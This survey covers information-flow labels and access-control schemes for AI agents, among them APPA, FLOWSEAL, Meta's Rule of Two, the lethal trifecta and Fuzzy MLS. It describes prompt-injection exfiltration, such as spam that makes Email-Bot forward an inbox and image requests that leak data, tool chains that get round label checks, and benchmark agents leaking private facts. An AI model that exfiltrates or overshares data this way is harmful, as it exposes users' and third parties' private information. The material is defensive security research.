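An agent blocked by a strict label can't get past the block by reading more, so APPA, from Kravchenko and colleagues, responds to a block with a list of ways to proceed. The agent might first have to complete a required step, such as a review. It might ask an approved person or program to authorise that one call, or use a registered tool that removes personal details. If the block concerns something the agent is about to read, the agent can read it in a temporary branch.

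A branch starts with a copy of the conversation and its current label, so an agent can't escape its restrictions by opening one. Suppose a support agent needs to read a public bug report and then update an internal database. It opens a branch that may return only a ticket number, a severity level and the name of a component. The branch reads the report and fills in the three fields, and the harness discards the rest of its text. The main agent's label doesn't change, so it can still update the database.

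The fixed form doesn't by itself make the answer safe. A manipulated branch can choose the wrong severity level, and a ticket number can encode part of a secret. Kravchenko and colleagues let whoever sets up the system decide which returned values to endorse or declassify. Discarding a branch also doesn't undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an email.

APPA checks both the current label and the label that a call would produce, which matters for tools that read and send data in a single step. One of the test tools reads a confidential ledger and emails it to someone outside the company. APPA adds the ledger's label first and blocks the call before the tool reads anything. Checking only the current label would allow the email, because the context window contains nothing secret before the call.

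The researchers tested APPA with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. On Bench-Corp, a set of 20 multi-step office scenarios, it completed 87% to 91% of tasks, depending on the model and instructions, and no attack succeeded in 600 runs. Versions with permissive rules completed 90.0% to 92.5%, but 30.0% to 39.5% of attacks succeeded. On AgentThreatBench, which has 24 tasks, APPA completed 64.2% to 76.7%, and no attack succeeded in 720 runs.

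Much of APPA's usefulness came from giving the agent ways to continue after a block. With GPT-5.6 Luna on Bench-Corp, task completion fell to 56.5% without the branches and to 35.0% without the list of remedies. No attacks succeeded in either case.

The paper also reports that two versions of FIDES completed only 36% to 46% of Bench-Corp's tasks and let 26% to 35% of attacks succeed. Kravchenko and colleagues configured both versions themselves, without rules for several things the scenarios tested, such as the order of steps and the exact recipient. The results therefore reflect the missing rules more than a weakness in hiding data. The absence of successful attacks in 1,320 runs is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the runs repeat the same 44 tasks.

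### What the guarantees assume

All these systems rely on the software around the model to carry and check the labels correctly. They also treat the user's request as trusted. If Ana pastes a stranger's text into her request, the software will treat it as her own words unless she marks it.

Each tool must label data correctly and send it only where the harness has approved. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent with one tool that sends messages and is allowed to handle private data, and another that reads sent messages and labels everything it returns as public. The agent could send a secret to its own user, read it back with the second tool and then post it anywhere, and each call would pass its check. A tool could also send data to an address the harness hadn't approved, and a check on the requested address wouldn't reveal it.

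Above all, the labels have to be right when the data enters the system. Zhong and colleagues expect developers to supply the labels and acknowledge that this will probably be a burden. Costa and colleagues treat an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, although someone may have since shared the message with others. They marked a field in the AgentDojo benchmark as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a company has no list of the attacks it will face.

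## How far can the labels be trusted?

Hiding sensitive text from an agent works only if the text has the right label. If somebody had marked Ana's payroll sheet as readable by everyone, FIDES would have put the salaries into the planner's context window and allowed them in an email. Software can also fail to act on a correct label, as Microsoft's Copilot did in early 2026. Even when a label is correct and the software enforces it, an agent can tell a permitted reader far more than that person needs to know.

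### Missing labels and cautious ones

The effect of a missing label depends on what the software does by default. In Microsoft 365, an administrator can write a rule that blocks Copilot from using any email or document marked Confidential, as Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) explains. The rule doesn't cover an unmarked payroll sheet, so Copilot could still use it to answer anyone with permission to open it.

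*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite default. Its gate sits between an assistant and a document store and blocks anything the policy doesn't expressly permit, so the assistant can't open unlabelled files. This is safer, but in a company with years of unlabelled files, the assistant would find very little.

Software can fill in some missing labels from existing records. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) takes ownership labels from email sender fields, document access lists and contact databases. But an access list shows who can read a file, which may not match who should. If Ana once put the payroll sheet in a folder open to all staff, the software would label the sheet as readable by all staff.

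People who label data by hand have a reason to choose too high a level. An official who marks a document too low may be blamed for a leak, while marking it too high hurts colleagues who never get to see it. The American classification order counters this by requiring the lower level in doubtful cases, but an employee writing an email may have no such rule to follow.

A label that is too low can let a secret out, which can't be undone, and the company may not even notice. A label that is too high stops somebody from doing their work, and they are likely to notice and report it. For a single document, it often makes sense to choose the stricter label when in doubt. With an agent, doing so blocks more work because of label creep.

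### Classifying documents by machine

A model can read files much faster than people can. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (Zainab, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 16,000 American diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks. Officials had classified each cable when they wrote it. The study reduced those classifications to two groups, sensitive and non-sensitive, and measured how often each model agreed with the officials.

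Many cables also had their classification marked in the text, such as with a "(C)" for Confidential at the start of a paragraph. With these marks left in, a simple model based on word frequencies agreed with the officials 99% of the time. After the researchers removed them, agreement fell to 86%. A company that tests a classifier on files with visible markings could similarly overestimate its accuracy, since the files that most need a classifier have no markings.

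The best of the six was BERT, a small language model from 2018, which agreed with the officials on 89.1% of the cables. Its error rates correspond to roughly these numbers:

| Officials' classification | BERT chose "sensitive" | BERT chose "non-sensitive" |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 7,270 | 1,120 |
| Non-sensitive | 610 | 7,000 |

About half of these cables were sensitive, but the share in an ordinary company is probably much smaller. If 500 of a company's 10,000 files were sensitive and the error rates stayed the same, the model would catch 433 of the sensitive files and miss about 67. It would also flag about 770 harmless files, more than the number of sensitive files it caught. An agent that opened 20 harmless files would have an 81% chance of opening at least one that was labeled too strictly.

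BERT was handicapped by a limit of 256 tokens per cable, so it processed only part of at least half the sensitive ones. A newer model could process whole cables, but it would still learn from the officials' decisions. If the officials over-classified, a model that reproduced their decisions perfectly would over-classify too.

Who may read a document is harder to predict than how sensitive it is. Thornton and colleagues wrote labels for 105 invented clinic documents and asked six language models to reproduce them. Each label included a sensitivity tier, such as "clinical" or "financial", and a list of roles allowed to read the document. The models chose the right tier for 78% to 86% of documents, but the lowest score for the list of roles was 23%.

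A diagnosis in a document is evidence that the document is medical, but it doesn't show whether the clinic lets billing staff read it. Similarly, a model could detect salaries in Ana's sheet, but nothing in the sheet would show that Ben may read it and the company's lawyer may not.

The models were also inconsistent. When the researchers repeated an identical request five times, the new labels changed 13 to 124 of the 2,520 access decisions, depending on the model and its settings. Larger models, more reasoning and majority votes didn't solve the problem.

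Thornton and colleagues also tested the models on 214 disclosures from court cases under HIPAA, the American health privacy law. The most accurate model was right 87.8% of the time, but it allowed 11 of the 20 prohibited disclosures. If the other 194 were lawful, a program that approved everything would have scored 90.7%. A company choosing a classifier therefore needs to know how much sensitive data it misses as well as its overall accuracy.

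Classifying a document with a hosted model can disclose its contents. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) describes TorchSight, a classifier that avoids this by running on an organisation's own computers.

Thornton and colleagues conclude that accountable people should write the access policy. A model could still save them time by suggesting a sensitivity tier, as long as a person decides who may read each kind of document.

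### Copilot and the Confidential label

On 21 January 2026, customers began reporting that Copilot Chat was using emails marked Confidential, despite company rules against it. In advisory CW1226324, dated 3 February, Microsoft attributed the problem to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. On 10 February, Microsoft said that a fix was reaching customers and that it expected to finish the rollout by 24 February. Office365ITPros points out that Microsoft hadn't explained whether the fault was new or had always existed, so it may have begun well before the first report.

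When the rule works, Copilot withholds the contents of a marked email. The site's author tested the repaired version with a Confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose its contents. That reply still confirms that a confidential email about the project exists.

Other folders appeared to be unaffected, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* notes that the sent emails presumably contained whole threads, including other people's messages.

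Microsoft responded that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see" (Underhill, 2026, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*). It also told the BBC, in a statement quoted by DIGIT, that its access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact". If so, the harm was limited, because nobody could use the fault to read a colleague's drafts.

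But the customers' rule was about what Copilot could process. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* argues that this made the user's own right to read the emails irrelevant. A company can have good reasons to let an employee read an email but keep it from an assistant. The sender may not have agreed to let an AI service process it. The employee might also paste a summary into another message without realising that the source was confidential. And as EchoLeak showed, an outsider may be able to steal whatever the assistant reads on the employee's behalf.

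The check that failed was ordinary software outside the model, where the designs in this field try to put their checks, and such software can have bugs too. Banerjee (2026) asked on Microsoft's help site, in *If emails marked with sensitivity labels can become available to Copilot*, how vulnerable the protections were, and a volunteer moderator replied that nothing can protect data from code changes. A governance specialist in The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* argues that a customer's security is only as strong as the provider's latest update.

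Customers can't inspect every update, but they can test whether Copilot still respects the labels. A company could place a harmless email marked Confidential in each folder, ask Copilot for the email's contents and repeat the test regularly. Office365ITPros notes that checking Sent Items should have been an easy test for Microsoft to run. A company can also keep its most sensitive files where Copilot has no permission to read them, so that a fault in the label check doesn't expose them.

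### Contextual integrity

Some disclosures are wrong even when the label is right and the software enforces it. In 2004, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which a flow of information is proper if it follows the norms of its setting. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) lists the five things that describe a flow. Changing one or two of them can make a proper disclosure improper.

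| | Proper | Improper |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A patient | The same patient |
| Sender | The patient's doctor | The same doctor |
| Recipient | A specialist | The patient's employer |
| Type of information | A diagnosis | The same diagnosis |
| Terms | In confidence, for treatment | Without the patient's consent |

The diagnosis is equally sensitive in both columns, so a level such as "Confidential" can't distinguish them. A reader set can distinguish them by including the specialist and leaving out the employer, but it doesn't record the terms on which the specialist may receive the diagnosis or what the specialist may use it for.

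Ana's payroll sheet has the same problem. Suppose Ben asks Ana's assistant for the total wage bill and it sends him every employee's salary. The label permits the message because Ben is in the sheet's reader set, although he needed only the total. If Cy, the company's lawyer, asks for his own salary, the harness blocks the answer because he isn't in the reader set.

### How well do agents judge a disclosure?

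An agent can read the request and see who is asking, so its judgment might seem more reliable than a label for these decisions. Researchers have mostly tested this by giving models a mix of facts, only some of which belong in the message they have to write.

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) uses ten invented people, with an average of 147 facts about each on subjects such as health, finances and legal troubles. A model received all the facts about one person and wrote messages on that person's behalf, for example to a landlord or a bank. The researchers had GPT-5 judge which facts belonged in each message, using three points of view that ranged from very protective of privacy to unconcerned about it. They kept only the judgements on which all three agreed.

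Over five attempts at each task, GPT-4o revealed 14.8% of the private facts at least once in a message where they didn't belong, and Qwen-3 32B revealed 69.1%. One message to a landlord mentioned a suspended nursing licence, and another to a company's benefits coordinator included the case number of a divorce.

The 14.8% and 69.1% figures are cumulative, not the share of messages that leaked something. GPT-5 revealed 0.1% of the private facts after one task, 9.6% after 40 tasks and 25.1% after five attempts at each task. An assistant that seems careful in a short trial can therefore leak a good deal over months of use.

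The models often recognised which subject was relevant but not which details were. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it shared most of the necessary financial information but also some that the office didn't need. Stricter instructions reduced the leaks, but the model then left out more necessary facts.

*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) notes that many of the benchmark's facts make sense only alongside others, and that the published version lacks labels for a large part of the data. Another weakness is that the models wrote single messages without using tools.

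Fu and colleagues moved the test into a simulated office, where agents searched email, chats and calendars. In one of their 125 scenarios, a data scientist asks an agent to request money for more computing power. The agent finds the usage figures that support the request, along with records of the data scientist playing video games while the computers were down.

The nine models included information they shouldn't have in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, but it also left out nearly half of the necessary information. GPT-5 conveyed 93% of the necessary information and leaked something in 27.8% of cases. Instructing it to withhold sensitive information lowered its leak rate to 21.3%, but the share of necessary information it conveyed also fell to 81%. When users listed where the agent should look, the share of cases with a leak nearly doubled.

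Newer models still make these mistakes. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks across 11 applications. On the first attempt, the share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, a recruiter asked for an update on a candidate, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sent the hiring manager details from a background check.

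These rates are much higher than an ordinary user should expect. The researchers worded the tasks to make oversharing more likely, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing. They then kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked something.

On average, the agents leaked 17.1% of the credit card details and 29.4% of the social security numbers they were supposed to protect, but 76.5% of the booking details and 84.7% of the personal preferences. They were better at withholding information that is sensitive almost everywhere than information that is private only in a particular context, which is what contextual integrity is mostly about.

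The leak rate also depended on the software around the model. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5% of tasks with Claude Code and 43.6% with OpenClaw. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) warns that fine-tuning a model to be helpful may also make it more likely to share private details where they don't belong, such as by mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A company would therefore have to repeat its tests whenever the model or that software changed.

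### Taking the decision away from the agent

Labels are crude, but a program can check them without relying on the agent's judgement. The gate that Thornton and colleagues built never reads the text of a request, so the wording can't change its decision. If the gate makes a mistake, someone can find and correct the faulty label or rule, but there is no comparable way to correct a single bad judgement inside a model.

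Shim and colleagues measured how much this matters when an outsider tries to extract information. They began with a strict prompt that told the agent to verify who was asking and get consent before sharing anything. Earlier attacks on agents with this prompt had extracted only 1.9% to 3.0% of the sensitive items.

The researchers then designed attacks in which the disclosure looked like routine teamwork or took place in a different application from the request. None used prompt injection. The leak rate rose to between 43.8% and 75.6%, because the agent often didn't identify the information it was sharing as private and so never began the checks.

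An alternative, FLOWSEAL, labels each sensitive record with its owner and tracks which records the agent has read. Ordinary code intercepts every outgoing message or edit. If the recipient lacks the owner's approval, the code sends the proposed text and the protected records to a separate model, which returns only "safe" or "blocked". Against the new attacks, the leak rate fell to between 0.5% and 2.3%. Agents using FLOWSEAL completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 44.7% under the strict prompt.

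FLOWSEAL still needs some judgement from a model. The researchers showed how much it needs by replacing the separate model with a fixed answer and repeating one of the attacks.

| Separate model's answer | Sensitive items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Its own judgement | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Always "blocked" | 1.3% | 0% |
| Always "safe" | 24.9% | 79.4% |

When the system could only answer "blocked", the labels stopped nearly every leak but also all useful work, partly because no recipient in the test had approval and the owners ignored requests for it. The separate model makes the system usable by recognising harmless text, which amounts to declassifying it. A mistake by that model can still release a secret, but its job is much narrower than the agent's. An outsider also can't avoid the check by disguising the request, because the code checks every message to an unapproved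 recipient.

FLOWSEAL also blocked or delayed sharing that the owner would have allowed. In a separate test, the researchers told owners to consent whenever the agent asked. Agents using FLOWSEAL shared only 32.7% of the requested items, while agents with other defences shared 61.0% to 85.6%. FLOWSEAL's agents shared less mainly because they asked for consent less often.

Labels can also include more of the context. *AskWearables* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a system for health data from devices such as smartwatches. A user gives each agent access to particular measurements for a particular purpose. When the agent asks a question, tested code calculates the answer and releases it in the least detailed form that is sufficient, which might be a flag, a range, exact values or, if necessary, the raw record.

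The system leaked once in 300 privacy tests. When the models had the whole record in their context windows, they leaked in 55% of runs. That figure combines nine models, some of them small, so it isn't the rate for the best ones. The restrictions also lowered accuracy on one set of answerable health questions, to 50%, compared with 56% for models that could see the whole record.

A similar rule would solve the problem with Ben's request. The payroll sheet's label could let him have totals for budgeting, but individual salaries only for running the payroll. The assistant would then receive the wage bill as a single number, and it couldn't send Ben the salaries by mistake because they would never enter its context window. Ana would have to define those purposes in advance, and a question she hadn't foreseen would still need her decision.

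## What goes wrong when only data, only permissions or only stakes sets the level?

Even a correct label describes only the data, so it can't stop an agent from deleting a company's public website. Basing safeguards only on the permissions of the agent's tools, or only on the stakes of its task, also fails on ordinary tasks. Some rules therefore combine several measures. Meta's Rule of Two uses three yes-or-no questions, and a 2007 IBM design estimates risk as a number.

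### The best case for each measure

Many organisations have already labelled their important files, and software can check a file's label before an agent opens it. Checking at that point can keep a secret out of the context window and away from the operator of a hosted model. It also doesn't require predicting what the agent will do next.

Permissions are harder to get around, because ordinary software enforces them whatever the model does. An administrator can also list an agent's permissions and test each one. But OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential doesn't by itself establish which actions an agent is authorised to take.

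An organisation ultimately cares about the stakes. It protects the payroll sheet because a leak would hurt people, and it restricts the delete command because someone could lose data permanently. Measuring the harm directly also covers damage unrelated to secrecy, such as a wrong drug dose or a bad contract.

### Four tasks

Suppose a company has three settings for its agents. Under light safeguards, the agent acts and the software keeps a log. Under medium safeguards, software also checks the content of each action before it runs. Under strict safeguards, a person with authority over the data or system has to approve the result first. The company chooses the setting by one measure alone:

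- **Data:** the strictest label in the context window. Public data gives light safeguards, internal data medium and restricted data strict.
- **Permissions:** the most powerful tool the task needs. Reading and email give light safeguards, editing medium, and deleting or paying strict.
- **Stakes:** a score that a manager gives each type of task in advance, based on how much harm a mistake could do and how hard it would be to undo.

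| Task | Setting it needs | Data alone | Permissions alone | Stakes alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show payroll figures to Ben on screen | Light | Strict | Light | Light |
| Delete a live public database | Strict | Light | Strict | Strict |
| Send a public notice after reading payroll | Medium | Strict | Light | Light |
| Compile 5,000 harmless records into a revealing profile | Strict | Light | Light | Light or strict |

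The data rule gets all four cases wrong. It over-protects the figures on Ben's screen, which he may see and which go nowhere else, and the notice, which only needs a check for stray salaries. It under-protects the database because there are no secrets in it, and the profile because all 5,000 records are public. A reader set would correct only the first mistake, since Ben is on the payroll sheet's list.

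The permissions rule gets the first two tasks right. It under-protects the notice, because sending email counts as a light permission whatever the agent has read. The company could move email up to strict, but then someone would have to approve every lunch reminder. The rule also under-protects the profile, because gathering records takes only a search tool. It doesn't over-protect any of these four tasks, but it would over-protect deleting a scratch copy of the database, which needs the same tool as deleting the live one.

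The stakes rule also gets the first two right. But a manager would probably give "send a public notice" a low score in advance, since anyone may read the notice. This notice is riskier because the payroll sheet is in the context window, and only a label records that. The score for the profile depends on how someone describes the task. "Look up public records" sounds safer than "find out where an employee lives and when she is out", though the agent might open the same pages for both.

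The company could instead score each action as the agent requests it. That would account for more of the circumstances, but if an agent made 5,000 lookups, no single one would raise the score. If a model did the scoring, an attacker could make a harmful action look routine, as the email about a restructuring did in OpenAI's tests. Scoring at that stage would also be too late to keep a secret from the operator of a hosted model.

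The rules fail for different reasons on these four tasks, which is why combining them can help. The tasks were chosen to make the measures diverge, so they don't show how often each rule would fail in a normal week.

### The lethal trifecta

The best-known combination comes from the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection". Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent all three of the following:

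- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally.

To steal data, an attacker needs untrusted content to deliver the instruction, private data to take, and an outward channel to send it through. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. The trifecta therefore combines the sensitivity and trust labels with permissions.

One tool can supply all three. An email account contains private messages, receives text from strangers and can send replies. The GitHub attack, in which an agent copied private projects into a public one, also needed just one set of tools. Ways to send data out are easy to overlook because any web request can carry data, including one that loads an image. A link can also carry data out if the user clicks on it.

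Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers have found this flaw since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and Amazon Q. The products' makers usually fixed it by closing the outward channel. But many people now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, to connect tools from different suppliers to one agent. These users can assemble the trifecta themselves, and no single supplier can then fix the flaw.

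Willison is also suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security. If 50 malicious emails each had an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one did would be 92%.

### Meta's Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only the theft of data. An injected instruction can also make an agent delete files or pay a stranger. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, covers these attacks as well by widening two of the three conditions:

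- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file, a booking or a database. Under Meta's rule, an agent may have at most two of the three properties in one session. If a job requires all three and the agent can't start again with a fresh context window, it has to work under supervision, through approval by a person or "another reliable means of validation". Meta says the rule is necessary until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections.

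Meta also drew on a rule for Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome. Willison (2025) explains in *Chromium Docs* that the rule dates from 2019 and lets programmers combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Code that reads web pages can't avoid untrustworthy inputs, so it needs a safer language or fewer privileges.

Meta's main example is Email-Bot, a hypothetical assistant that reads a user's mail and sends replies. The user receives a spam email containing instructions for the bot to gather the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. A bot with all three properties can carry out those instructions. Meta describes three ways to prevent this.

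| Properties kept | Change to Email-Bot | Why the attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | It processes mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends | The spam never enters the context window |
| A and C | It has no access to sensitive data or systems, for instance because it runs in a test environment | The bot has nothing valuable to send |
| A and B | It sends new mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | The stolen text can't reach the attacker |

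The first version can't summarise a message from a new customer, and it is safe only if nobody breaks into a friend's account. The second is safe but can't do much with a real inbox. The third does most of what the user wanted and interrupts the user only for messages to people outside the trusted list. However, its protection for those messages depends on the person who checks them, and Meta warns that users may confirm a warning blindly.

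Meta's other examples show how much detail a real design needs. A travel assistant searches the web and holds the user's private information, so it has A and B. It must ask before making a reservation or paying a deposit. It can open only web addresses that trusted sources returned, because an agent can hide a secret in an address it builds itself. A research assistant with A and C can fill in forms anywhere on the web, but works in an isolated browser without the user's saved logins. A coding agent with B and C changes a company's live systems without waiting for approval, but software filters everything it reads by author.

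### Changing the rules mid-session

An agent can also switch from one pair of properties to another. In Meta's example, the agent starts with A and C, browses the internet, and then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The reverse order wouldn't work, because removing the agent's access to internal systems would still leave what it had read in its context window.

Ana's assistant could likewise send the update first, then give up email before it opens the payroll sheet and the stranger's message. But the assistant, or whoever sets it up, would have to know the right order before it starts.

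Software can make such switches automatically. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) analyses a monitor that revokes some of an agent's tools when the agent reads untrusted content and restores them after a trusted input or in a fresh session. Waiting for a fresh session is safer, because a trusted message doesn't remove the untrusted text from the context window. The monitor can also check the details of a request, such as whether a payee is on an approved list.

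One of its case studies shows why it matters which tools are revoked. An email containing injected instructions makes the agent request different images depending on the private data it has read. Anyone who can see the requests learns something about the data, even if the agent may only load images from approved sites. The proposed fix is to revoke image loading as soon as the agent reads anything untrusted.

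### Is untrusted input plus power safe?

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the Rule of Two because it covered attacks that the trifecta left out. But he soon added an objection, which he also posted to Hacker News as simonw (2025). Meta's diagram has three overlapping circles, one for each property. According to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the diagram is labelled "Safe" wherever two circles overlap and "Danger" in the centre, where all three do. Willison argued that the overlap of A and C isn't safe, because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change state may do harm without access to anything private.

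An agent with permission to maintain the live public database from the four tasks, for example, might also read bug reports from the public. If a report contained an instruction to delete everything and the agent followed it, the company would lose the database even though the agent had no private data to leak.

Meta has a possible answer, because property B includes "sensitive systems" as well as private data. If a live database counts as a sensitive system, the agent has all three properties and needs supervision. Meta's example of A and C fits this reading, since that version of Email-Bot can't reach any sensitive system. But someone has to decide which systems are sensitive, and the natural test is how much harm an agent could do to them. The rule would then depend on a judgement of stakes, even though stakes aren't part of its wording. Willison observed that adding an exception for A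 and C would spoil the rule's simplicity.

The Rule of Two also covers only prompt injection, which limits how well it handles the four tasks. If the agent has read nothing untrusted, it may show Ben his figures, delete the live database and send the notice unsupervised. That is right for Ben's figures, but the other two tasks can go wrong without an injection, because the agent could delete the wrong database or paste a salary into the notice. If the stranger's email is in the context window, the agent would have all three properties, so sending the notice would need supervision. The profile may need only property A, since the agent just reads public pages and reports to its user, so the rule permits it.

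Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover threats such as agent mistakes, excessive privileges and help for attackers, and calls it a supplement to giving agents as few permissions as possible. The rule works best as a minimum standard. An agent with all three properties and no supervision is dangerous, but one with only two may still need more safeguards.

### Adding severity to the rules

*NEXUS* (2026) describes a more detailed combination. Its software checks each step against nine fixed rules, including rules on permissions, irreversible actions, access to sensitive data, network access, spending limits and suspicious patterns. Each violation has a severity of low, medium, high or critical. For example, a wildcard file operation, such as one on all files ending in ".csv", is a medium violation, and a privileged operation triggered by untrusted input is a high one.

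This scheme would handle the live database better than the Rule of Two, because deleting the database is irreversible whether or not an attacker is involved. It could also distinguish deleting one file from deleting a whole folder.

The system also inspects the details of each step, such as file paths, database fields and web addresses. This raised its F1 score for detecting sensitive access from 0.273 to 1.000. F1 is high only when a system catches most real cases and raises few false alarms. Rules about types of action had missed much of the sensitive access because the danger depended on which file or field the agent used. But the inspector looks for known patterns, so a perfect score on test cases doesn't show whether it would catch a salary file called "notes2".

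None of the nine rules obviously catches a profile built from 5,000 separate lookups. A spending limit might stop the agent after a while, but it would also stop a harmless project of the same size.

### Spending risk instead of avoiding it

Risk-adaptive access control replaces fixed rules with an estimate of how risky each request is. An early argument for it came from *Horizontal Integration*, a report that JASON completed for the Department of Defense in December 2004. FAS's *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports* describes JASON as an independent group of scientists that has advised the American government since 1960.

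According to Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004), the panel's report described a classification system so rigid that people avoided it. The military treated images from Predator drones in Iraq as unclassified and protected them with improvised procedures. People also classified documents at too low a level so that they could carry them between meetings more easily. The strict rules therefore left some information less protected than it might have been under a looser system.

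In its report, JASON proposed that the government decide how many secret and top secret documents it could tolerate losing in a year, then share more information until it reached that limit. The limit had to be above zero because every operation carries some risk, and JASON called minimising risk "the wrong metric".

JASON also wanted to measure the risk of each transaction instead of giving each document a single level. The Washington Times (2004) quotes the report's comparison between "soft access", in which a cleared person sees a document once on a secure screen, and "hard access", in which the same person gets a paper copy. Soft access is less risky, just as showing Ben the payroll figures is less risky than emailing him the sheet. A sensitivity label can't record this difference because the document is the same in both cases.

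J. William Leonard, who ran the office that oversees American classification, broadly agreed with the criticism but distinguished sharply between the battlefield and the bureaucracy in Washington. Secrecy News added that JASON hadn't considered how agencies benefit politically from secrecy, or the obstacles to a new system. Official guidance eventually moved in this direction. In March 2017, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence told intelligence agencies to weigh the likelihood and severity of risk when they classify information (FAS 2017).

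### Fuzzy MLS, with numbers

Researchers from IBM and the Department of Defense turned the idea into a formula. Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, started from Bell and LaPadula's rules, which can be read as assuming that a person with the right clearance will never leak a document and that anyone else certainly will. Fuzzy MLS allows for chances in between:

```
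risk = value of the information × chance of unauthorised disclosure
```

The value is the damage a leak would do. The system allows low-risk requests, refuses high-risk ones, and allows those in between with extra safeguards. An organisation can move the boundaries between these levels as its circumstances change. In the paper's example, a brokerage widens access during a market crisis, when not knowing something could do more damage than a leak.

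The chance of disclosure, P, combines two others:

```
P = P1 + P2 − P1 × P2
```

P1 is the chance that the reader is tempted into leaking the information on purpose. P2 is the chance of an accidental leak, minus the part the organisation accepts because the reader needs the information. Subtracting P1 × P2 avoids counting the same leak twice.

To estimate P1, Cheng and colleagues give documents and readers a level on the same scale and calculate a "temptation index", TI. With the sample settings in the paper, the formulas are:

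```
TI = 10^(document level − reader level) / (11 − document level)
P1 = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − TI))
```

The temptation index increases with the document's level and decreases with the reader's level. It approaches infinity as the document's level nears 11, because the researchers thought machines shouldn't make decisions about such sensitive material.

Ana's payroll sheet can serve as an example. All the levels, values, P2 figures and boundaries here are invented. The sheet is at level 4, and a leak would cost £10,000. The company allows any request with a risk below £1,000 and denies any above £5,000. Ben is at level 5, and his P2 is 1% because he needs the sheet for his job. His risk works out as follows:

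```
TI   = 10^(4 − 5) / (11 − 4) = 0.1 / 7 = 0.014
P1   = 1 / (1 + e^2.986) = 0.048
P    = 0.048 + 0.01 − (0.048 × 0.01) = 0.058
risk = £10,000 × 0.058 = £580
```

The same calculation for two other invented readers puts them in the other two bands.

| Reader | Level | P1 | P2 | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 5 | 4.8% | 1% | £580 | Allow |
| A finance trainee | 3 | 17.2% | 8% | £2,380 | Allow with safeguards |
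| A temporary worker | 2 | Almost 100% | 8% | £10,000 | Deny |

The extra safeguards for the trainee could include those Cheng and colleagues suggest: detailed audits to deter misuse, an isolated program or secure room to prevent accidents, and a limit on how much information the reader receives at once. Audits would deter an agent less, but isolation and limits on output would still work.

With these settings, P1 never falls below 4.7%, even for the most trusted reader. A file worth £1 million would therefore carry a risk of at least £47,000 for everyone, and the company's boundaries would lock out even its chief executive. The settings need careful adjustment, and Cheng and colleagues expected organisations to tune them with experience.

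### Risk budgets and the 5,000 records

Fuzzy MLS can also give each person a risk budget, which in one version works like a credit card. The trainee's request would deduct £1,380 from that budget, the amount by which it exceeds the £1,000 boundary, leaving less for later requests. Managers would periodically compare what people achieved with the risk they took. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a fund manager who occasionally needs detailed information about one stock. Fixed rules would give the fund manager access to the secrets of every major stock or none, but a budget allows access to one at a time and leaves a record of each choice.

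Budgets offer a way to deal with combinations of harmless records, which joins can't restrict. Cheng and colleagues explored giving each record a small probability of being as sensitive as the whole collection. Suppose a leak of the profile would be as damaging as a leak of the payroll sheet, and each of the 5,000 records has a 1-in-5,000 chance of being equally sensitive. Reading one record would cost Ben about 12p of his budget, and reading all 5,000 would cost £580, the same as opening the payroll sheet.

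This works only if every request reduces the budget. The credit-card version deducts only risk above the £1,000 boundary, so all 5,000 lookups would leave the budget unchanged. The version IBM built into System S, a prototype data-analysis system, deducts the full risk of each request. Even then, the budget can't distinguish 5,000 records about one employee from 5,000 about unrelated people. Someone also has to suspect that the collection is sensitive before the agent starts reading.

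### Probabilities under attack

IBM's researchers used Fuzzy MLS only to decide what people could read. In System S, ordinary programs stayed under fixed rules that prevented them from reading data above their level or writing data to a lower one. An agent is also a program, so the same design would have kept it under those rules.

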